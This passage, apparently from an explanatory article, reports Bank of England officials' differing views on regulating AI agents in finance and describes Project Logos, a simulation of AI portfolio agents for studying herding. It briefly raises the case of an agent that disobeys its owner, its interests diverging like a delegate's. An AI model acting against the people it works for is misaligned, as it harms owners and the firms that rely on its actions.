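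Hall and Breeden seem to differ on what to do. Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*) and suggested that the rules might have to change. Hall compared AI agents to human employees and other delegates, whose interests have never matched their employers' exactly, and stressed governance and compliance with existing rules without calling for new ones. The comparison works well for a single agent that disobeys its owner but is less helpful for a herd, in which every agent may be obeying its owner and the harm comes from how alike they are.

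The Bank is now studying that case directly in Project Logos, which simulates markets where AI agents manage portfolios. It is working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The simulation would probably exaggerate herding if every agent used the same model and understate it if each used a different one, so a realistic test needs data on how many firms share a supplier and how differently they use its models.
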